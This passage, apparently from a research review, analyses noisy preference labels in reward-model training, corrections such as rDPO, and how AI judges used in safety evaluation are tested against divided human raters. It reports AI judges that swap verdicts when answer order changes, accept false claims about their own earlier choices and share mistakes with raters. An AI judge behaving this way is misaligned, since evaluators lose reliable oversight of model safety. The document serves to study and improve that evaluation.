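They measured success with AUROC, here the probability that a model ranks a random strongly contested pair as more contested than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On HelpSteer2, the best score rose from 0.489 for ordinary reward models to 0.648 for the version that predicts ratings. On MultiPref, it rose from 0.494 to 0.615 for the version with a variance. That version predicted the preferred answer as accurately as an ordinary model.

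Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing, partly because the test treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. But pairs that everyone considers equal also have small gaps.

An AUROC of 0.648 is an improvement but still weak for practical use. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly contested. If the model's scores are normally distributed, a filter that wrongly flags a fifth of the other pairs would catch about 38% of the contested ones, and only about a quarter of the flagged pairs would be contested. Developers could use the filter to choose pairs for extra human labels, but it is too inaccurate to replace those labels. Predicting disagreement also doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give.

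### What each remedy assumes

Developers have several ways to deal with unreliable labels, and each suits a different kind of error:

| Remedy | Main assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair | Raters make independent errors | Shared biases; a majority vote also hides minority tastes |
| Dropping weak preferences | Weak preferences are mostly noise | The model sees few examples of nearly equal answers |
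| Correcting for an overall flip rate | Every label is equally likely to be wrong | Errors that depend on the answers |
| Correcting individual labels | Labels that the model contradicts are usually wrong | Close pairs and minority tastes |
| Predicting a distribution | The text shows which answers will divide people | Disagreements that depend on who happens to be rating |
| Better annotation | Raters miss errors or lack information | Real differences in taste |

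Collecting several labels per pair is the simplest remedy but not always the best use of money. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Under the factor of (1 − 2ε)², one pair with that majority label is worth about 0.63 perfectly labeled pairs, while three pairs with one label each are together worth about 1.08. When new pairs are cheap, a developer should usually label more pairs for training and save repeated labels for the test set, where errors distort the measured accuracy.

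Dropping weak preferences can make a reward model look better than it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated slight preferences less often than strong ones. Of the 673 comparisons with a preference, researchers used only the 291 in which one answer was "much better" to train and test their model. Its 72.8% accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it would predict choices when slight preferences are included.

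### Correcting the loss

Chowdhury and colleagues developed their correction for DPO, which does without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. Let L_A be the ordinary loss when the label favors A, and L_B the loss when it favors B. If the label says A, their method, called rDPO, uses

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L_A − εL_B) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true label is A and 20% of labels are flipped. The training label is then A 80% of the time, with a loss of (0.8L_A − 0.2L_B) / 0.6, and B 20% of the time, with a loss of (0.8L_B − 0.2L_A) / 0.6. The average loss, weighted by how often each label occurs, is exactly L_A, the loss with no flips.

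An older method, cDPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)L_A + εL_B instead. This discourages extreme confidence, but it shrinks preferences toward 50% a second time, after the flips have already done so. In the first example, flips turned a 90% preference into 74%. A model trained with cDPO would predict 64%, while rDPO would restore the 90%.

The correction in rDPO could make a model overfit badly when data is limited. Ordinary training pushes less on a pair as the model fits that pair's label more closely. rDPO adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, even on labels that are wrong. At a flip rate of 40%, this constant is twice the largest push that ordinary training can apply.

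In Chowdhury and colleagues' own test, rDPO outperformed ordinary DPO and cDPO. They used 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to train a small language model to write positive movie reviews, and scored the reviews with an automatic sentiment classifier. Reviews averaged 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. When they trained a separate reward model first, correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. These conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers knew the flip rate, flipped all labels with equal probability and had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

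Luo and colleagues later compared five methods on about 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the answers from each method's chatbot higher than those from a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. A rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
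|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO helped, but far less than in the movie-review test, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. The last two methods judge each label separately. PLC-DPO, by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treats each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie, depending on how well it fits the current model. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, fully trusts labels that the model agrees with, and gives less weight to those it strongly contradicts.

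These two methods may help mainly by keeping the model from fitting any label too closely. Finding and repairing flipped labels probably doesn't account for most of their success. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, exactly what random selection would have produced. RW-DPO was more selective, but still flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when there were no flips to repair.

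Human judges might not have seen the same improvement. The evaluation used a reward model, with its own learned preferences, as the judge, and both methods slightly lowered the chatbot's accuracy at predicting the unflipped preferences.

The older corrections, cDPO and rDPO, also had disappointing results on ordinary data without added flips. Cho and colleagues trained three models on an existing preference dataset and compared them with ordinary DPO on similar questions. cDPO won 47–49% of comparisons and rDPO 47–50%, so neither was clearly better than no correction. PLC-DPO won 52–59%.

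Another approach avoids having to know the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which the losses under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant c. With flips, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)L_A + ε(c − L_A) = (1 − 2ε)L_A + εc

Flipped labels shrink the loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. The drawback is that a model trained with such a loss learns mainly which answer wins and little about how strong the preference is.

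If labeling errors depend on the answers being compared, a correction has to model that dependence. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested this by flipping labels with a probability that depended on features such as length. Ordinary DPO lost accuracy fastest, cDPO and rDPO were moderately robust, and a method that learned to predict the flips did best. But the experiment generated the flips from features that this method could use. With real labels, developers don't know which features cause errors, and a model that treats a label as an error because of length may override someone's real preference for a longer answer.

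No method can reliably detect every flip from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true preference probabilities, and expected half of the labels to be flipped, would misjudge whether a given label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true score gap. This error rate is 10% for a 90–10 preference but 40% for a 60–40 preference, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Flips on close pairs are the hardest to detect, but they should also do the least harm.

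Minority tastes are a more serious problem for methods that correct individual labels. If 30% of people firmly prefer short answers, the predictions of a model that has learned the majority's preference will conflict with their labels, just as they would with random mistakes. Down-weighting or reversing those labels would make the minority's preferences even harder to learn. Developers could check for this by testing whether the labels a method corrects come disproportionately from particular annotators.

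### Better annotation

Developers can also try to prevent errors. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of having people check preference labels. The same annotators worked on three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks. The researchers then used each set to improve a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators worked with | Score | Gain |
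|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities a good answer needs and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full procedure, annotators had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

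Before the comparison, the researchers trained a model on each of the three sets, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The gain from 0.4 to 1.1 is only slightly larger than that. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain by differences between the sets.

This supports the view that some disagreement comes from mistakes that people would correct with better information. Many of the benchmark questions test facts, mathematics or code, where people can check which answer is right with a search engine or by running a program. The result probably applies less to matters of taste, such as how much detail someone wants about necklaces, because these tools can't settle them.

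The AI assistants may also have supplied some of the better judgments. But in a related test, Liu and colleagues had AI models check labels without human help, and the score rose by only 0.1 points, so the people seem to have contributed a lot.

The full procedure presumably took longer per pair, and the other two groups weren't given extra pairs to compensate. More data might not have closed the gap, since in another test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the original. But most of those pairs originally had no human labels, so this isn't good evidence about the effect of adding more pairs with ordinary human labels.

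A fairer comparison would give each method the same budget, so that annotators working without tools could label more pairs. It should also have different people label some of the same pairs under each method, to show whether tools increase agreement. Researchers could report results separately for factual questions and questions of taste.

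## Safety evaluation and AI judges when human raters disagree

Safety researchers rely on human judgments for questions that no automatic test can settle, such as which of two answers is less harmful, whether a chatbot was right to refuse, or which research proposal is better. They increasingly give these questions to an AI judge, a language model that compares or rates outputs in place of a person. They usually decide whether the judge is good enough by comparing its answers with human labels, which is hard when the raters disagree.

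### Harm ratings without the less consistent raters

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). An AI model wrote the requests, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who proposed the four response types described earlier, reanalyzed these ratings. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering.

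The raters saw each request only once, so "inconsistent" doesn't mean that they changed their answers. The researchers had three AI models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores, drawn at random

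A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as between unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of a weak or absent preference.

Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from asking how to support a friend to asking how to injure oneself. One rater finds the whole subject alarming and scores all five between 90 and 100. Another scores them 5, 20, 40, 70 and 100. The second rater distinguishes between the requests much better, but will probably get the higher inconsistency ratio.

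The average rating of the more consistent half of the raters is 13.2 points higher than that of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, from its more consistent half and from its less consistent half. They used a rating of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful" and took the majority verdict. The verdict differed from the whole group's on 17 of 150 requests (11%) when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150. That is roughly the share of requests on which the two halves disagree, because the whole group's result lies between theirs and only one half can differ from it on any request.

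The panels always had five raters, so panel size can't explain the flips. But the researchers didn't run a control that removed half of the raters at random. If the share of people who call a request harmful ranged evenly from 20% to 80% across the 150 requests, removing a random half would flip about ten verdicts. The 17 flips are probably more than chance would produce, but chance could account for many of them.

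Limiting panels to five people may matter more than who is in the pool. If 60% of people consider a request harmful, most members of a five-person panel will judge it not harmful about 32% of the time.

Filtering could also remove a point of view, because raters with higher inconsistency ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). The filter therefore mainly removes people who find borderline requests acceptable. It probably wouldn't remove any one demographic group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted the ratio. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm ratings, but personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation.

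Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases raters toward permissive judgments of harm. But the same correlation would appear if permissive raters judged each request on its details while strict raters reacted to the topic. The researchers could test this with the three pairs of equivalent requests mentioned earlier. If people with high ratios are inconsistent, their ratings of the two requests in each pair should also differ more.

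A better filter would use repeated ratings of the same requests. Even then, researchers should compare it with removing the same number of people at random, and check whether the people it removes share an opinion. They should also publish the results with and without the filter, because a developer may want to know if a third of people see nothing wrong with a request.

### Disagreement over refusals

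People disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should refuse. In one comparison from the MultiPref dataset, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. In one answer the chatbot refused, and in the other it called this a fascinating question and began to help.

Zhang and colleagues linked 5% of MultiPref's divided pairs to disagreement over whether to refuse and 20% to disagreement over how to refuse, or about 2% and 8% of the whole dataset. These figures don't show how often raters disagree when they see a refusal, because that also depends on how many refusals raters agreed on.

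The researchers then gave the pairs to an AI judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner:

| Human judgments of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Some significantly preferred each answer | 76.0% | 65.0% |

In MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie when people are divided. That is debatable, because if three of four people prefer an answer, naming it the winner correctly predicts the majority. But anyone who sees only the judge's verdict can't tell a 3–1 split from a unanimous preference.

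The judge also tended to favor certain kinds of answer. On divided pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and otherwise called a tie. Between two refusals, it usually chose one that suggested professional help over one that didn't (77% to 12%). Refusals that plainly stated the chatbot could not comply lost 71% of the time. To show that the judge is biased, researchers would need to compare these rates with the human votes on the same pairs. If most people also preferred the complying answers, the judge may only be reflecting the majority.

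A developer whose chatbot refuses whenever a request might be dangerous will get a lower score. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 requests (5% of the total) most likely to divide people, and read them. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time.

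Six other requests were ambiguous, and the chatbot that asked the user what they meant lost in five of them. Six cases are too few to show much, because if each outcome were a coin flip, at least five losses would occur about 11% of the time. But a separate test on ambiguous requests had a similar result. An AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification.

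The effect on a chatbot's total score may be small. The 21 requests make up about 2% of WildBench, so a chatbot that refused all of them would lose about one percentage point from its overall win rate if it would otherwise have won half of them. That could still reverse the order of two nearly equal chatbots, and the effect would be larger in a benchmark with more borderline requests.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. This makes sense for measuring general ability, but a safety evaluation that left out every contested request would omit many of the hardest decisions. Developers could instead put these requests in a separate test and score the answers against a written policy, such as refusing when a certain share of people consider a request dangerous. Reporting how people voted alongside the score would show readers how contested the policy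 is.

### Testing a judge against divided labels

An AI judge can't match every human label when people label the same pair differently, so a fair test compares the judge's rate of agreement with human labels to the reliability ceiling, the highest rate possible given that disagreement.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) gives an example from outside safety research. It tests JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In one test, people read pairs of survey answers about how interest rates work and chose the more knowledgeable one. On the 140 pairs with more than one judgment, two people agreed 75.2% of the time, and JEV matched 80.1% of the 357 judgments. Denney and DiGiuseppe calculate that no model could have matched more than 87.1%.

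That limit is correct for those 357 judgments but too high for new ones. It seems to come from counting how many judgments match the most common choice on each pair, and there were only two or three judgments per pair. When two people disagree, any choice matches one of them, so two judgments per pair would give a limit of 75% even if everyone tossed coins. The formula given earlier, applied to 75.2% agreement, gives a limit for new judgments between 75.2% and 85.5%. JEV's 80.1% is about halfway between these, with a margin of error of roughly five points, so JEV might predict people almost as well as possible, or it might fall several points short.

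*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an AI judge is good enough to replace the people who label the data. The test requires at least three people who have labeled the same items. Researchers set one person aside and check, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. The judge's score is the share of items on which it agrees with the others at least as well as the person does. The person's score works the same way, so ties count for both.

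The AI judge beats a person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the time and money the judge saves, and suggested values range from 0.1 when replacing crowdworkers to 0.2 when replacing experts. Researchers repeat this comparison for each person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test uses every person's answers instead of a single "correct" label, but the allowance can make it very easy to pass. Suppose that three people each choose the answer most people prefer with probability q, that the judge does so with probability a, and that all errors are independent. The judge's score minus the person's is then, on average,

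(2q − 1)(a − q)

If q is 0.85, two people agree on about 75% of pairs. With an allowance of 0.1 and enough items, a judge would pass if it chose the majority's preferred answer more than 71% of the time. With an allowance of 0.2, the threshold falls to 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The larger allowance is meant for judges that replace experts, who often make the decisions where errors do the most harm. Researchers who use the test for safety decisions should set the allowance close to zero.

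Tests based on ratings can also overstate how well an AI judge performs. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI models scored scientific research proposals. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human panel's averages by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for a human reviewer. But according to the study, AI judges may reproduce typical human scores without consistently distinguishing stronger proposals from weaker ones.

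For example, suppose a panel scores three proposals 2, 3 and 4. A judge that gives every proposal a 3 is off by only 0.67 on average, but it doesn't identify the best one. A strict reviewer who scores them 1, 2 and 3 is off by a full point each time but ranks them in the same order as the panel. A judge that will be used to choose between proposals should therefore be tested on how well it ranks them.

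### How consistent AI judges are

AI judges usually repeat their answers when they receive the same input, but a small change to the input can alter the result. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV the same 493 comparisons a second time, it chose the same winner in 98.6% of them. It changed its choice on 8.8% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two survey answers. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave the same answer to repeated requests 95% to 97% of the time.

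JEV reports a probability for each possible answer, including a tie, and most of these changes happened when its highest probability was low. When that probability was below 50%, swapping the order changed the winner 37% of the time. When it was above 85%, swapping almost never changed the winner. Researchers can therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge does not clearly favor either response.

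In the separate experiment on AI judges mentioned earlier, Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, and found that weak preferences were easier to switch than strong ones.

This result means something different for language models than for people. A person who has just made a choice can remember it, but a model can usually check only the text in front of it. Accepting a false statement about its earlier choice is a more serious failure when the text includes that choice, because otherwise the model has nothing to check the statement against. Either way, as with people, a judge's defense of a verdict is poor evidence that it reached that verdict. Evaluators should record the judge's first answer and test its consistency by presenting the same pair in a new conversation, without mentioning the earlier choice.

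### Judging safety research proposals

If AI systems are to take over safety research, they will have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark called TASTE to test this (unrelated to the TASTE study of designers). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

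The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, Baig, Joren and Benton compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the answers 77% of the time across the 85 pairs where this check was possible.

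The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time. The researchers considered every other model's score too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and some proposals appear in ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A model that misjudged a proposal that appears in ten pairs could lose up to 11 percentage points. If the pairs were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. If the overlap makes them only as informative as 46 independent pairs, the interval runs from 46% to 74%.

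Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60% between a third and half of the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. This is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky, but both tests used the same small set of pairs.

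The gap between Fable 5 and people is somewhat better established. The human estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the 17-point difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error, or 1.8 times if the overlap halves the effective number of pairs. The benchmark would need about 263 independent pairs to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

The lowest score among the 19 models was about 41%. A model that guessed at random on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so differences within that range are weak evidence of which model has better judgment. A score clearly below 40% would mean that the model was responding to a relevant feature of the pairs but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

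Baig, Joren and Benton found that the AI models probably made some of their mistakes by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models saw the same instructions as the human researchers, which said not to focus on this. With the question removed, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so this amounts to about three more correct answers per model. Swapping the order of the proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and the models whose probabilities moved most tended to score worst.

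The 77% also overstates how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of pairs written for the same question, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, but most of the increase seems to come from the filter. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after the discussions. Among judgments with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 65 to 76 comparisons, that increase could easily be due to chance.

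TASTE leaves out the pairs on which no researcher was confident, so a model could do as well as people on it yet be of little help with most proposals. The benchmark is still useful, because if experts see a clear difference and a model can't predict it, the model probably isn't ready to choose research projects. But the experts may have had too little time to form a good opinion. One reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough time or resources for a considered judgment.

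### Noise and shared error

Careless or inconsistent judgments can hide a real safety difference. Like randomly flipped labels, they shrink chatbot A's measured lead over chatbot B, so a small study may find no significant difference. A developer might then wrongly conclude that B is just as safe. Collecting more judgments would solve this problem.

Collecting more judgments doesn't help if raters make the same mistake. Suppose two chatbots each write a program, and the neater one contains a security flaw that only a specialist would notice. Nearly all raters might prefer the neater program, however often the test was repeated. An AI judge that detected the flaw and chose the other program would then fail any test of its agreement with these raters, while a judge that missed the flaw and chose the neater program would pass.

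The recorded discussions between TASTE's researchers suggest that both kinds of error matter in judging research. An AI model sorted the causes of their disagreements, attributing 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes if the other researcher notices them. The model attributed another 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on future AI systems. On those questions, two researchers may agree because they share a forecast that later turns out to be wrong.

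Agreement between AI judges can be misleading for the same reason. In the survey-answer test, JEV and six other models each agreed with the majority of the rest on 87% to 95% of pairs, but with the human judgments on 74% to 82%. Some of this gap comes from human inconsistency, which limits how often any model can agree with the human judgments. But models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, so a panel of AI judges can be less independent than it looks.

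A judge can also be consistently wrong on its own. When JEV decided whether tweets were about content moderation, it gave the same answer in 98.7% of comparisons between repeated runs. But on a different question, it marked about 69 of 166 tweets as describing moderation as a problem, while the human coders had marked five. The researchers had to reconstruct the instructions for that question, so the wording may partly explain the mismatch. Comparing repeated runs could not have revealed it.

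To find errors that human raters and AI judges share, evaluators need some test cases where the right choice is known independently of the raters' opinions. They can include programs with known security flaws, or medical answers that a specialist has checked, and measure how often people and AI judges choose the dangerous response. If a judge misses 10% of dangerous responses, evaluators need 29 test cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one miss, or 59 if it misses 5%.

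Research proposals have no answer key, but the results of funded projects eventually provide some evidence of how good the proposals were. A research organization could fund a few proposals its experts rejected along with those they preferred. People who don't know which were which could later assess what each project found.
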